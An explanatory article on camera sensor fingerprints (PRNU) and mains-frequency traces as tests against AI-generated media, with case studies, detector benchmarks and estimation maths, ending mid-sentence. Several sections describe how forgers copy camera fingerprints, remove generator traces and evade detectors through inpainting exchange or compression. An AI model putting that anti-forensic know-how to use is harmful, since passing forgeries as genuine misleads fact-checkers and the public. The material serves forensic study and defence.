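# Camera sensor fingerprints and mains-frequency traces as tests of authenticity against AI-generated media

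## What a recording can be tested for

Multimedia forensics is the study of where photographs, video and sound recordings came from and what happened to them afterwards. Two of its methods rely on physical traces left unintentionally in recordings. The pixels of a camera's sensor differ slightly in their sensitivity to light, and this fixed pattern, called photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU), leaves a faint imprint on nearly every picture the sensor takes. Mains electricity alternates at a nominal 50 or 60 cycles a second, but the actual frequency, called the electric network frequency (ENF), varies slightly from moment to moment. The variations are nearly the same across a whole power grid, and a sound recorder can pick up the frequency as a low hum. Examiners use PRNU to link pictures to cameras and ENF to date recordings. Both methods can also be used to test whether media is AI-generated,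 because generated pictures and voices never passed through a camera sensor or microphone.

Two disputes from the summer of 2026 illustrate what people want from such tests. On July 12 the office of Mitch McConnell, a Republican senator from Kentucky who had spent weeks out of public view after a hospitalization, released a photograph of him propped on pillows beside his wife, holding a newspaper. PolitiFact reported that some social media users thought parts of the picture looked AI-generated, while others took it for a recycled or altered photograph from 2023, when McConnell was hospitalized after a fall. According to *We Now Require Expert Testimony to Believe a Photo*, a post on the blog ethicore, the doubters pointed to the newspaper's lettering, a blurred tag on the senator's shirt, a change of skin tone at the wrist and the lack of an IV line. Matthew Stamm, a professor at Drexel University,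 analysed the pixels with a doctoral student and found no evidence of AI generation. Other forensic experts told PolitiFact the same.

A Reddit user posted the 25-second voice recording in November 2025. The speaker, whom the post identified as Jeremy Moss, a Michigan state senator running for Congress, says that the whole purpose of his campaign is to ensure continued US support for Israel. Few people heard the clip until July 2026, when Moss's opponent in the Democratic primary shared it. Moss called it "either stitched and edited together or just a complete fabrication", according to NOTUS's *Michigan Congressional Candidate Says Viral Clip of His Voice Is a ‘Fabrication’*. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, ran the clip through his company's voice detector and found no sign of AI generation. He also heard no splices, and the file's metadata (descriptive fields that a device writes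 into a file) suggested that it came from an iPhone. But none of this established who made the recording, whether the voice was Moss's, or what came before and after the excerpt, as Goodwin (2026) reported in *The mystery behind an audio clip that helped upend a Senate race*.

### Five questions about one file

"Is it real?" covers at least five questions, and evidence on one of them can be worthless for the next:

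1. Did a generator produce it?
2. Which device recorded it?
3. When did the device record it?
4. Did anyone alter it afterwards?
5. Is the scene what people take it to be?

People who doubted the McConnell photograph raised different questions. A finding that no generator made it answers Loomer, the activist who questioned its newspaper text, but doesn't address the 2023 theory, because a genuine old photograph would pass any test for synthesis. Moss's denial likewise combines a claim about editing with one about generation. Farid's detector tests for generation, and he listened for editing. The metadata are evidence about the device, but they only narrow it to a product line that millions of people own.

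Metadata can help an investigator a great deal when the original file is available. WebJosh's *Did Mark Carney's campaign post an AI-generated photo*, a repost of a CBC News investigation, describes how the Canadian campaign handed over the original of a disputed picture. Its metadata gave the camera and the exact time, and CBC's own footage of the rally showed the photographer in the background at that time. But metadata can be wrong if the camera's clock is wrong. According to PetaPixel's *Photographer Has Two Sets of Photos Falsely Accused of Being Fake* (2026), CBS San Diego turned down a photographer's pictures of flamingos because the metadata dated them to 2000; he had never set the camera's clock properly. Social networks also routinely strip metadata from uploads, and anyone with a little skill can rewrite it.

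That photographer also had trouble with the fifth question that day. Viewers insisted that his pictures of a wave breaking in front of a city skyline were composites, and one bet him $1,000 that he could not prove otherwise. He had used a very long telephoto lens, which makes distant things look close together. Real footage can also give a false impression. Verdoliva (2020), in *Media Forensics and DeepFakes*, describes a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, that somebody slowed down until she seemed drunk, without using an AI generator.

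Verdoliva uses three categories from MediFor, a research programme that the US defence research agency DARPA launched in 2016. Physical integrity concerns whether the shadows and perspective are consistent, digital integrity whether the traces of capture and processing are consistent, and semantic integrity whether the content fits what other sources establish. PRNU and ENF are tests of digital integrity. They can help identify the recording device, establish the time of recording and detect some kinds of alteration, but a sensor pattern cannot show that an event was staged.

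### Two kinds of test

A learned detector is a classifier trained on real and synthetic examples to tell them apart. Given a new file, it returns a score. *Synthetic Image Verification in the Era of Generative AI* (Tariang, Corvi and colleagues, 2024) surveys the evidence such detectors can use. Image generators enlarge small internal representations into full pictures, which leaves regular marks, invisible to the eye, that appear as sharp peaks in the picture's frequency spectrum. Where the peaks are missing, synthetic images still tend to differ from photographs at medium and high frequencies. Another method feeds the picture through a diffusion model (a generator that builds images by removing noise in steps) and measures how well the model reconstructs it, since such models reproduce generated images more accurately than real ones. All of this is evidence of synthesis, and how reliable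 it is depends on how closely the generator resembles those in the training data.

A physical trace test checks whether a file carries the mark of one specific capture process. For a photograph, the examiner subtracts a denoised copy from the picture and correlates the remaining noise residual with a reference fingerprint, an estimate of one camera's PRNU built from several of its images. For a sound recording, the examiner compares the hum with a grid reference record, a time-stamped log of the mains frequency. A generator doesn't go through either capture process, so its output should not match either reference.

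Neither comparison needs examples of synthetic media. Verdoliva sorts forensic methods by the prior knowledge they require: blind methods use only the file itself, one-class methods need only genuine data, and supervised methods need both genuine and manipulated examples. Matching a photograph to a camera is a one-class method. A supervised detector may fail on a new generator simply because the generator is unfamiliar, but a reference fingerprint does not have this weakness. Matching does require the camera or other pictures taken with it. McConnell's staff could presumably have provided one or the other. Nobody has publicly identified the device that recorded Moss's clip. Comparing the clip's hum with the grid's log would not require knowing the device, but 25 seconds of hum is probably too short to date.

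Image generators leave fingerprints of their own, so the presence of structured, camera-like noise is very weak evidence that a picture came from a camera. Physical evidence requires a match with the fingerprint of a particular sensor. Averaging the noise residuals of many images from one generator reveals a weak, stable pattern that varies with the model's architecture and training data. *Boon or Bane* (2026), a study of smartphone pictures, therefore examines whether such patterns interfere with camera matching.

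Some recent systems fall between the two kinds. *Beyond Real or Fake* (2026) describes a network that learns camera traces. It is trained to group images from the same sensor and to distinguish camera images from edited ones. It outputs a continuous camera score, separate from any real-or-fake verdict. The network is still a learned detector, so its results depend on the cameras and edits in its training data.

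### Error rates and thresholds

Both kinds of test produce a number, and somebody has to choose a threshold, which involves a trade-off between true positives and false positives. Suppose a learned detector scores ten pictures from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning "more probably synthetic". The five synthetic pictures score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and the five genuine ones score 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags four of the synthetic pictures, a true-positive rate of 80%, and one of the genuine ones, a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 reduces the false-positive rate to 0% but also reduces the true-positive rate to 60%.

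The AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. If each synthetic picture is paired with each genuine one, the AUC is the fraction of pairs in which the synthetic picture has the higher score. Here that happens in 22 of the 25 pairs, so the AUC is 0.88. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

Researchers often report the AUC alone, which can make a detector look much more useful than it is. If a new generator's pictures all score between 0.30 and 0.45 and every genuine photograph scores below 0.25, the AUC is a perfect 1, but a user who leaves the threshold at 0.5 catches none of the fakes. Tariang and colleagues show a real case with a detector trained on images from ProGAN, an early face and object generator. A threshold of zero separates ProGAN's images cleanly from real ones, but detecting images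 from Adobe's Firefly requires a lower threshold. An examiner with a single disputed file of unknown origin cannot tell which threshold applies.

The word "positive" also means different things in the two kinds of test. A positive from a learned detector means that it classified a photograph as fake, so a false positive is a genuine photograph labelled fake. In camera matching, a positive supports the claim that a picture came from a particular camera, and a false positive links the picture to a camera that did not take it.

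Goljan and colleagues published the best-known error rates for camera matching in 2009, from an experiment with more than a million images from several thousand devices. They scored each comparison by its peak-to-correlation energy (PCE), which compares the correlation at the best alignment of picture and fingerprint with the average level at other alignments. Kirchner (2022) reports in *Sensor Fingerprints* that, at a threshold of 60, the test attributed 97.62% of pictures to the right camera, with a false-positive rate of 2.4 in 100,000. Many examiners have used that threshold since.

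### Why a missing trace means less than a match

About 24 in a million comparisons with the wrong camera would pass the threshold by chance, while about 23,800 in a million with the right camera would fall short. The miss rate was therefore roughly a thousand times the false-match rate. The test used uncropped images and was done before most photos were taken on smartphones.

A miss rate of 2.4% would make a failed match good evidence against a camera, but the rate rises, by an amount nobody can state in advance, outside the conditions in which it was measured. Camera matching works only when each pixel of the picture lines up with the sensor element that recorded it. Kirchner lists several kinds of in-camera processing that break this alignment: software that straightens lines curved by a zoom lens, electronic video stabilisation, and high-dynamic-range modes, which fuse several exposures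 and may shift different regions by different amounts. Heavy compression and low resolution weaken the sensor pattern itself, and entirely black or overexposed pictures never contain it. A picture processed by a phone and then by a social network may have undergone most of these changes without anyone trying to hide anything. Likewise, a genuine voice memo recorded in a field far from any mains wiring has no mains hum.

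Even a reliable failure to match a camera's fingerprint shows only that this camera did not take the picture, and any of billions of others could have. To conclude that a generator made it, an examiner needs a further premise, usually somebody's claim that the picture came from that camera. *Addressing Deepfake Issue in Selfie banking through camera based authentication* (2025) describes PRNU as a way to detect deepfakes through inconsistencies in sensor noise or its absence. The premise can hold in banking. A bank that already had the fingerprint of a customer's phone, and controlled the app that took the selfie, could reasonably treat a missing fingerprint as a warning, whereas a newspaper with a picture from a stranger could not. The paper also notes that PRNU methods struggle with low-resolution and compressed media.

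A match is positive evidence of a recording's origin, which a clean result from a learned detector can't provide. Experts found "no evidence of AI generation" in both the McConnell photograph and the Moss clip, but this meant only that they had failed to find any. Moss could go on calling the clip a fabrication, and nobody else could show whether he was right. Goodwin connects the episode with what researchers call the liar's dividend: now that convincing fakes exist, a politician can easily dismiss an authentic recording. A finding that "this phone took this picture" would be much harder to dismiss. How much harder depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the match is if the phone did take the picture than if it did not.

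### Four levels of attacker

That ratio assumes that a match is either genuine or accidental, but a forger may also produce one deliberately. The difficulty depends on what the forger knows and has access to, and four cases cover most situations.

| Attacker | What the attacker has | Photograph | Sound recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | No knowledge of the test | Publishes the generator's output as it is | Publishes the synthetic voice as it is |
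| Aware, without data | Knowledge of the test, nothing from the target | Can imitate cameras in general | Can add a hum, but not the right one for the date |
| Aware, with public data | The target's published photos, or the grid record | Can estimate the target's fingerprint | Can look up the frequency for the date |
| Aware, with the device | The camera or recorder itself | Can take new pictures with the real sensor | Can make new recordings with the real recorder |

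Physical traces work best against an attacker who doesn't know about the test, when the remaining errors are accidental. An attacker who knows about the test but has no data on the target can still fool some tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack* (2026) describes SpoC, a method that uses a neural network to add the traces of a camera *model* to an image. It fooled both classifiers that identify camera models and detectors of generated images. Every unit of a model shares these traces, so SpoC does not imitate an individual sensor. The same attacker could more easily submit a small, heavily compressed file, so that the missing fingerprint doesn't look suspicious.

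Published photographs carry the fingerprint of the camera that took them, so a forger can estimate the fingerprint from them and add it to an image that the camera never took. This is called a fingerprint-copy attack. Examiners can counter it with the triangle test, which looks for extra correlation between the suspect image and the pictures the forger copied from. A 2024 survey of anti-forensics, cited in the 2026 paper, found that implanted fingerprints still leave detectable traces, but that the detectors for them are narrow and tied to particular techniques. For audio, the equivalent of the published photographs is the grid-frequency record, and a forger who has it can work from the same log as the examiner.

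An attacker who has the device does not need to forge the trace. Photographing a screen produces a picture with a genuine sensor fingerprint, and playing a synthetic voice in a room and recording it may capture genuine mains hum. That hum would date from the re-recording, however, so it could contradict a forger's claim that the audio is older.

Some attackers want to prevent a match. Kirchner describes methods for suppressing a camera's fingerprint, which researchers developed partly to protect journalists, activists and whistle-blowers from identification. The same methods would also help someone disown a genuine picture.

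Which attacker to assume depends on who is under suspicion. In the McConnell affair, doubters suspected the senator's own office, whose staff would have had access to the phone. A fingerprint match would have ruled out the possibility that someone there had typed a prompt and posted the result, but it would have been much weaker evidence against careful forgery. Nobody knows who first posted the Moss clip or what equipment or material they had.

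## Where learned detectors fail

Hany Farid could run the Moss clip through a learned detector without knowing who recorded it or on what device. Recent benchmarks suggest that these detectors are unreliable on files that differ from their training examples, as files often do.

### What a detector learns

Training adjusts an image detector to score generated images high and real ones low. Nobody specifies which differences it should use, so it can learn any that separate the two sets, including ones unrelated to generation. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) give an example in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*. Photographs usually reach a dataset as JPEG files and generated images often as lossless PNG files, so a detector can do well by recognising JPEG compression. Careful researchers now save both sets in the same format.

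Some video detectors analyze single frames, and others analyze changes between frames. A newer group uses multimodal language models, which can already describe a clip, after further training on real and generated videos.

Many synthetic voices pass through a vocoder, the component that turns a description of a sound's frequencies into a waveform. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) describes how developers trained one strong speech detector by balancing real and fake clips, adding noise, echo and compression to both, and passing genuine recordings through various vocoders to produce difficult fakes. However, according to *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026), training on vocoder output biases a detector towards narrow cues, such as breaks in phase and distorted formants (the resonances that distinguish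 one vowel from another). Performance collapsed on eight newer text-to-speech systems. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) gives a similar explanation for images, where the training data cover only a small part of what generators can produce, so detectors overfit to the generators in those data.

### New generators

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, matched 126,600 images from 2025 and 2026 versions of 26 generators with as many real pictures of similar subjects. They saved everything as JPEG, removed the metadata, and ran 15 published detectors as their developers had released them. Most detectors had an accuracy of about 50%, the same as guessing, and the best reached 55.4%. Three labelled nearly everything real, catching at most 0.2% of the generated images while getting more than 99% of the genuine ones right. Changing the threshold would not have made the detectors reliable,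 because average precision, which does not depend on the threshold, never exceeded 59.2%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Retraining on 12,660 images from AIGI-26, 5% of the collection, raised one detector's accuracy from 49.7% to 87.1%. The researchers' own network, MAFDNet, reached 88.5%. MAFDNet was still the most accurate detector on two other collections of recent images, DailyBench and Treasure-37, but its accuracy fell to 69.8% and 68.3%. The type of error also changed, with MAFDNet labelling 47% of the genuine pictures in Treasure-37 as generated. Another retrained detector recognised 76% of the genuine pictures in AIGI-26 but only 10% of those in DailyBench. DailyBench and Treasure-37 share several generators with AIGI-26, so new generators cannot explain the whole drop. The genuine pictures probably account for part of it, since detectors also learn from examples what real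 pictures look like.

In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other public events and had nine video generators continue each one from its first frame, as a forger might do with a news photograph. Seven conventional detectors had AUCs between 0.68 and 0.99 on earlier public tests, but their average AUC on the new clips was between 0.44 and 0.57, depending on the generator. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the genuine clips, they caught on average between 2.8% and 7.5% of the generated ones, about what random flagging would catch.

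The conventional detectors failed even without a real first frame. On clips generated from text alone, their mean AUC was 0.33, so they tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than the real footage. For multimodal models trained to detect generated video, the real frame did make a difference. Their true-positive rate fell from 70.5% on text-only clips to 42.7% on clips that began with a real frame.

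Researchers usually report a speech detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate at the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are equal. Guessing gives 50%, and lower is better. In *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) tested eight pretrained detectors on English and Spanish speech from seven recent text-to-speech systems and three recent systems that convert one person's voice into another's. The best detector had an equal error rate of 28.98%, and four of the eight had rates of 47% or more. On Seed-VC, one of the voice converters, every detector had a rate of at least 41%. The detectors were trained on different datasets, so their ranking is not very informative, but none would be accurate enough to settle a dispute over whether a recording is authentic.

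### Media from the wild

Researchers made the fakes in those tests themselves. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead used 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had come across in 2024. Most of this material came from social media or users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service, after somebody suspected manipulation. The collection is therefore harder to classify than a random sample of the internet, but closer to what a fact-checker receives. Nine open-source detectors had AUCs between 0.87 and 1.00 on the data in their original papers, and between 0.43 and 0.63 on this collection.

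Commercial detectors did better. The best correctly classified 78% of the videos, 82% of the images and 89% of the audio recordings. The audio figure is probably too high, because the labels depended partly on the kind of product being tested. When the labellers could not trace a recording to its source, they called it fake only if it sounded wrong and at least two commercial detectors agreed. Of the images that the best image product flagged, 99% were fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes.

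Chandra and colleagues also retrained the open-source detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. Audio detectors reached 82% to 86% accuracy, and video detectors reached at most 75%. Background music, which forgers often add, still reduced the audio detectors' accuracy by about 18% and made them miss many more fakes. Video detectors still struggled with clips in which only some of the faces were fake, because most are built on the assumption that a manipulation affects the whole video.

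One of the open-source image detectors, a small classifier built on a general-purpose vision network, had scored 63%, barely better than labeling every image fake, since about 61% of the collection was. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) got 81% out of the same approach, one point below the best commercial product. At least some of the collapse therefore comes from how people train and configure detectors, not from a limit of the method.

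Speech deepfake detectors also do worse on everyday recordings than on laboratory ones. In tests with *AUDDT* (2025), a toolkit that runs a detector on many datasets, its benchmark detector averaged 70.73% accuracy on speech deepfakes but was near chance on speech collected in the wild.

### Recompression and sharing

A disputed file has usually passed through at least one platform that resized and compressed it. Ding and colleagues applied compression, blur, noise and downscaling to their test images and found that nearly all the detectors became less accurate. Blur hurt MAFDNet most. A moderate amount lowered its accuracy from about 88% to 60%, and a stronger one brought it close to chance, because the network relies on fine texture, which blurring removes. Other detectors lose less accuracy when the damage is mild. In tests by Nebioglu and colleagues, JPEG compression reduced the accuracy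 of one strong academic detector from 94% to 80%, but Hive, a commercial service, fell only from 91% to 89%.

Real sharing combines several such steps. When Liang and colleagues simulated a clip's circulation on social media, the average share of fakes that the specially trained multimodal models caught (the true-positive rate) fell from 46.0% to 1.4%.

Sharma and Wang found that MP3 compression raised the equal error rate of their best speech detector from 26.7% to 48.4%, while white noise lowered it to 17.4%. These results are hard to interpret because the benchmark applied the changes only to the synthetic clips. The detector may have treated noise as a sign of a fake, in which case it would also have done worse on noisy genuine recordings. The MP3 figure has the same flaw, though compression plausibly does remove the fine spectral detail on which the detector relied. Detection was even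 worse for voices played aloud and recorded again, with the detector in *AUDDT* reaching an accuracy of 8.7%.

Compression also weakens a sensor fingerprint, so physical traces have no clear advantage here. They do differ in what an examiner can say afterwards, because a weak fingerprint match produces a low score, whereas a detector that has lost the cue it relies on may label the file "real" with high confidence.

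### The inpainting exchange

Inpainting fills a marked region of a photograph with generated content, for example by putting a bottle on an empty table. Most current tools use latent diffusion. An encoder compresses the whole photograph into a smaller representation, the generator fills in the marked part of that representation, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. The decoder therefore redraws the whole photograph, including the unmarked parts.

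Nebioglu and colleagues tested whether detectors respond to the generated content or to this redrawing. Their method, inpainting exchange, restores the original pixels everywhere outside the edit. The generated content is unchanged, so a detector that responds to it should give the same result as before.

The dataset contains 30,000 sets of three pictures, each with a real photograph, an inpainted version and an exchanged version. The photographs came from collections of faces, street scenes, indoor rooms and everyday subjects. Three generators did the inpainting, and every file went through the same JPEG compression. Half of the edits covered less than about 4% of the picture.

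On the exchanged fakes, the published detector Corvi2023 fell from 94.2% accuracy to 55.4%, and DDA, which was designed to avoid dataset biases, fell from 97.6% to 58.4%. The commercial services Hive and Sightengine fell from above 91% to about 55%. They still recognised genuine photographs, but caught only 10% and 12% of the exchanged fakes. B-Free, the most robust detector, kept an accuracy of 81.1%, mostly because it still caught large edits. When the edit covered less than 5% of the picture, it caught 95% of the ordinary inpaintings but 51% of the exchanged ones. A few detectors lost almost no accuracy, but they were already close to chance on ordinary inpainting.

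Further variants separated the possible causes. These are the shares that Corvi2023 flagged as fake:

| Picture | Contains generated content | Background redrawn by decoder | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | No | No | 1% |
| Real photograph passed through encoder and decoder | No | Yes | 91% |
| Inpainted picture with the real content put back inside the edit | No | Yes | 88% |
| Ordinary inpainting | Yes | Yes | 89% |
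| Exchanged picture | Yes | No | 11% |

The detector's verdict depended almost entirely on the background. It flagged photographs that showed exactly what the camera had recorded, and passed pictures with invented objects in them. Accuracy stayed low (59.3%) when the researchers blended the edges of the edit, so a visible join does not explain the result.

Their explanation is that the compressed representation has no room for random fine detail. Write a photograph as *x* = *s* + *n*, where *s* is the scene and *n* the sensor's noise, and call its compressed version *z*. A decoder trained to minimise squared error outputs roughly the average of all the photographs that share the same *z*, written E[*x* | *z*]. The variance of *x* has two parts:

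Var(*x*) = Var(E[*x* | *z*]) + E[Var(*x* | *z*)]

The decoder's output keeps only the first part. Noise that *z* does not record falls into the second part and is lost, so the redrawn picture has less power at the high frequencies, where noise dominates. The argument assumes that *z* records essentially none of the noise, and developers train real decoders on more than squared error. Still, passing photographs through the encoder and decoder, without generating anything, reproduced 97.3% of the change in the background's frequency spectrum, which is consistent with the argument.

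Nebioglu and colleagues found that ordinary inpainting destroyed the PRNU correlation in the background, and that the exchange restored it exactly because it copies the original pixels back. An examiner who has the camera could therefore notice ordinary inpainting by the missing fingerprint, but using the same tool to erase a speck of dust would remove the fingerprint too. After an exchange, most of the picture carries a genuine fingerprint, so a test on the whole picture would probably match it to the right camera despite the forged part. The edited region should still lack the fingerprint, which is a reason to test region by region.

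Exchanges also happen when nobody intends to fool a detector. Some common editing programs can keep the original background, and pictures straight from them reduced Corvi2023's accuracy to between 56.7% and 58.1%. People are also unreliable. In a study with 153 participants, accuracy was 63.8% on ordinary inpaintings and 56.2% on exchanged ones.

Retraining on exchanged pictures helped only partly. The best of four networks retrained this way scored 75.3% on exchanged pictures, compared with 98.4% when trained and tested on ordinary inpaintings. In another experiment, a network trained on an even mixture of both kinds scored 88.8% on ordinary inpaintings, 68.1% on exchanged ones and 57.8% on exchanged pictures from an unfamiliar generator. The study covers only latent diffusion. The researchers could not run the exchange on commercial editors that redraw the whole picture, because these editors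 do not indicate which region they changed.

### Removing and forging a generator's fingerprint

Someone who knows nothing about a detector can defeat it with an exchange. In *Smudged Fingerprints*, Yao and Juarez (2025) studied deliberate attacks on the fingerprint that a generator leaves in its images, which forensic methods use to identify the generator. They tested 14 such methods on face images from 12 generators, using two kinds of attack. Removal succeeds if the method no longer identifies the right generator, and forgery succeeds if it identifies a wrong one chosen by the attacker, which could implicate an innocent company. Both attacks had to change the image in ways that were practically invisible.

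The attacks need different amounts of access. An attacker with full access to the attribution system can calculate how each pixel affects its output. An attacker with partial access knows only which generators are the candidates, and trains a substitute classifier on images from each. An attack that works on the substitute may also work on the real system. An attacker with no access can only apply ordinary operations, such as compression, blur or resizing, in the hope of removing the fingerprint.

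Attackers with full access could easily remove the fingerprint, succeeding on more than 80% of the images for 11 of the 14 methods. The most accurate method identified the right generator for 98.5% of untouched images, but attackers with full access removed the fingerprint from all the images that method had classified correctly, and attackers with only a substitute removed it from 78% of them. Resizing alone erased the fingerprint in more than half of the images for six methods, and in 98.6% for one of them.

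Forgery was harder because the classifier has to give one chosen answer rather than any wrong one. When the attacker had full access, forgery succeeded on more than 97% of the images against four methods. With a substitute classifier, it never succeeded on more than about a quarter. An attacker without access to the target generator's images cannot attempt it.

One of the most resistant methods builds its fingerprint from noise residuals, which are also used to build a camera's reference fingerprint. An attacker with a substitute classifier removed the method's fingerprint from fewer than 10% of the images and forged it in 0.5%. But the method gave the right answer for only two thirds of untouched images, and both attacks almost always worked when the attacker had full access. These results don't show that PRNU is equally safe, since a forger can estimate a camera's fingerprint from its published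 photographs.

Yao and Juarez tested whether images could be traced to the generator that made them, not whether they could be identified as AI-generated. An image that can no longer be traced to its generator may still look synthetic to a detector. They also used only small face images, so the percentages may not hold for other pictures.

### What detectors do well

Unlike sensor fingerprints and mains-frequency traces, learned detectors work without a reference. A detector may be the only automatic test available for a picture from an anonymous account or a voice recording without mains hum.

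Some detectors also work on images from generators that were not in their training data. FOX, the detector in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), had a mean AUC of 0.934 on 14 image generators released after December 2024, compared with 0.888 for the best competing detector trained on the same data.

Better training data has greatly improved speech detectors. Amphion Team's *Teffic-Audio* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 1.454% over 14 test sets, which the developers credit to varied sources, balanced sampling and added distortions rather than a more complicated network. *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that detection of speech from MiniMax, a commercial system absent from the training data, improved from 76.48% to 91.94%. Sharma and Wang used different recordings and synthesis systems,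 so the gap between 1.454% and 28.98% doesn't show how much better the newer detectors are. The gap does suggest that the choice of test matters about as much as the choice of detector.

Retraining works, so a developer can respond to a new generator in the time it takes to collect examples of its output. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) presents a system designed for such updating, and takes its test media from the wild because detectors already score near the maximum on the older academic datasets. Until an update arrives, forgers can use the new generator against detectors that were not trained on its images. The update also needs genuine pictures as varied as those people will submit, or the detector will make more of the false accusations that Ding and colleagues recorded on Treasure-37.

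## How a camera is matched to its photographs

Camera matching needs no retraining when a new generator appears. It relies on a model of how a sensor turns light into numbers.

### Why a sensor leaves a pattern

A sensor is a grid of silicon pixels, each a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, that convert incoming light into electrons. The camera measures each pixel's charge and stores it as a brightness value, usually between 0 and 255. Some pixels collect slightly more electrons than others from the same light. Fridrich (2009), in *Advanced Steganographic and Digital Forensic Methods*, attributes these differences to small manufacturing errors in pixel size and to unevenness in the silicon. The differences hardly change over the sensor's life.

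Researchers model the recorded picture, pixel by pixel, as

*I* = *I*₀ + *I*₀*K* + noise

where *I* is the recorded brightness, *I*₀ is what a perfect sensor would have recorded, and *K* is the pixel's sensitivity error. A pixel that is 1% too sensitive has *K* = 0.01. The values of *K* for all the pixels together are the sensor's PRNU. The last term covers everything else, including random variation in the number of photons, errors in reading out the charge, and rounding by JPEG compression.

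The pattern is multiplicative because an oversensitive pixel collects a fixed percentage too many electrons. A pixel with *K* = 0.01 adds 2 levels to a true brightness of 200 but only 0.1 to a brightness of 10, where rounding and random noise hide it. An overexposed sky has no trace of the pattern, because a pixel that can hold no more electrons records the maximum value whatever its sensitivity.

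Most cameras also brighten dark tones by raising the measured value to a power of about 0.45, a step called gamma correction. Since (1 + *K*)^0.45 is approximately 1 + 0.45*K* when *K* is small, a 1% error shrinks to about 0.45% but stays proportional to the brightness, so the model still works on finished pictures.

The effect is too small to see in a single photograph, where the scene itself varies far more. Fridrich averaged 120 mid-grey pictures from a Canon G2, a 4-megapixel compact camera, to suppress the random noise. The remaining differences between pixels had a standard deviation of about 0.7 brightness levels, or roughly half a percent.

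### Separating the pattern from the scene

To suppress the scene, the examiner runs the picture through a denoising filter *F* and subtracts the result:

*W* = *I* − *F*(*I*)

Most researchers still use a filter from the first work on camera matching in the mid-2000s. It splits the picture into fine and coarse detail at four scales and measures how strong the detail is around each point. It removes detail that is no stronger than ordinary noise and keeps detail that is much stronger, such as the edge of a building. The removed part is the noise residual *W*, which is roughly *IK* plus other noise. No filter separates noise from picture detail perfectly, so parts of brickwork or foliage end up in the residual. Kirchner notes that other denoising filters have brought only moderate improvements.

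One residual is too noisy to show the pattern, so the examiner combines several. In picture number *k*, the ratio *W*ₖ/*I*ₖ is an estimate of *K* for a given pixel. If the noise in the residuals has the same variance σ² in every picture, this ratio has a variance of σ²/*I*ₖ², so bright pictures give much better estimates than dark ones. The best way to combine them is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, that is, by *I*ₖ². The weighted average simplifies to

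*K* ≈ Σ*WI* / Σ*I*²

with the sums running over the pictures. Statisticians call this the maximum-likelihood estimate, because it is the value of *K* that makes the observed residuals most probable if the noise is Gaussian (follows the bell curve).

Suppose a pixel's true *K* is 0.01, and it records a brightness of 200 in one picture and 20 in another. The pattern should contribute 2 and 0.2 to the residuals, but because of noise the examiner measures 2.5 and −1. Averaging the ratios of residual to brightness, 0.0125 and −0.05, gives about −0.019, which has the wrong sign. The weighted formula gives (2.5 × 200 − 1 × 20) / (200² + 20²) = 480 / 40,400, or about 0.012.

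The variance of the fingerprint estimate is σ²/Σ*I*², where σ² is the noise variance and *I* is the pixel's brightness in each picture, so it is inversely proportional to the number of similar pictures. An examiner who has the camera can photograph a bright, cloudy sky out of focus, which gives high brightness and almost no scene detail. Without the camera, 20 to 50 ordinary photographs are usually enough, according to Fridrich, and about half as many sky pictures would be as accurate.

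### Removing what other cameras share

The averaging keeps everything that recurs in the camera's pictures, including patterns that don't come from its particular sensor. Most sensors measure only one colour at each pixel, through a grid of red, green and blue filters, and software fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels. This interpolation leaves a regular pattern, as does JPEG compression, which processes a picture in small square blocks. Cameras of the same model share these patterns, so their estimated fingerprints would be slightly alike even though each sensor's own pattern is different.

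Much of what different cameras' fingerprints have in common shows up as periodic signals in the row and column averages. The examiner therefore subtracts each column's average from that column, then does the same for each row. Kirchner also recommends a filter that flattens peaks in the fingerprint's frequency spectrum. Fridrich found that leaving the regular patterns in could substantially raise the false-alarm rate. The discarded patterns can help identify the camera's model or brand.

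The result is the reference fingerprint. For colour pictures, Fridrich made a fingerprint for each colour channel and combined them using the weights that programs use to turn colour into grey. The earlier steps remove only regular patterns of the kinds described, and recent phone software adds others.

### Scoring a match

The examiner extracts the residual *W* from the disputed photograph and multiplies the reference fingerprint *K* by the photograph's brightness *I*. The product *IK* is the pattern this sensor should have left in the picture, strong in bright areas and weak in dark ones. The examiner then calculates the correlation ρ between *W* and *IK*, which would be 1 for identical patterns and is close to 0 for unrelated ones.

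Even with the right camera, the correlation ρ can be as low as 0.02, and whether that is statistically significant depends on the number of pixels. Correlations between unrelated noise patterns of *N* pixels scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*N*. For a million pixels this is 0.001, so a correlation of 0.02 is twenty standard deviations from zero.

The peak-to-correlation energy (PCE) measures the scatter from the picture itself. A program slides the fingerprint across the residual and calculates the correlation at every shift. At a wrong shift, the two patterns no longer line up pixel for pixel, so the correlation there is whatever chance produces. The PCE is the squared correlation at the best alignment divided by the average squared correlation at the others, leaving out a small square around the peak, usually 11 by 11 pixels. Since that average is about 1/*N* for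 random noise,

PCE ≈ *N*ρ²

*A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?* (Loison, Bammey and colleagues, 2026) uses a signed version of the score, which is negative when the correlation is negative, because a match should produce a positive correlation.

In the following illustration, the camera being tested took all four pictures:

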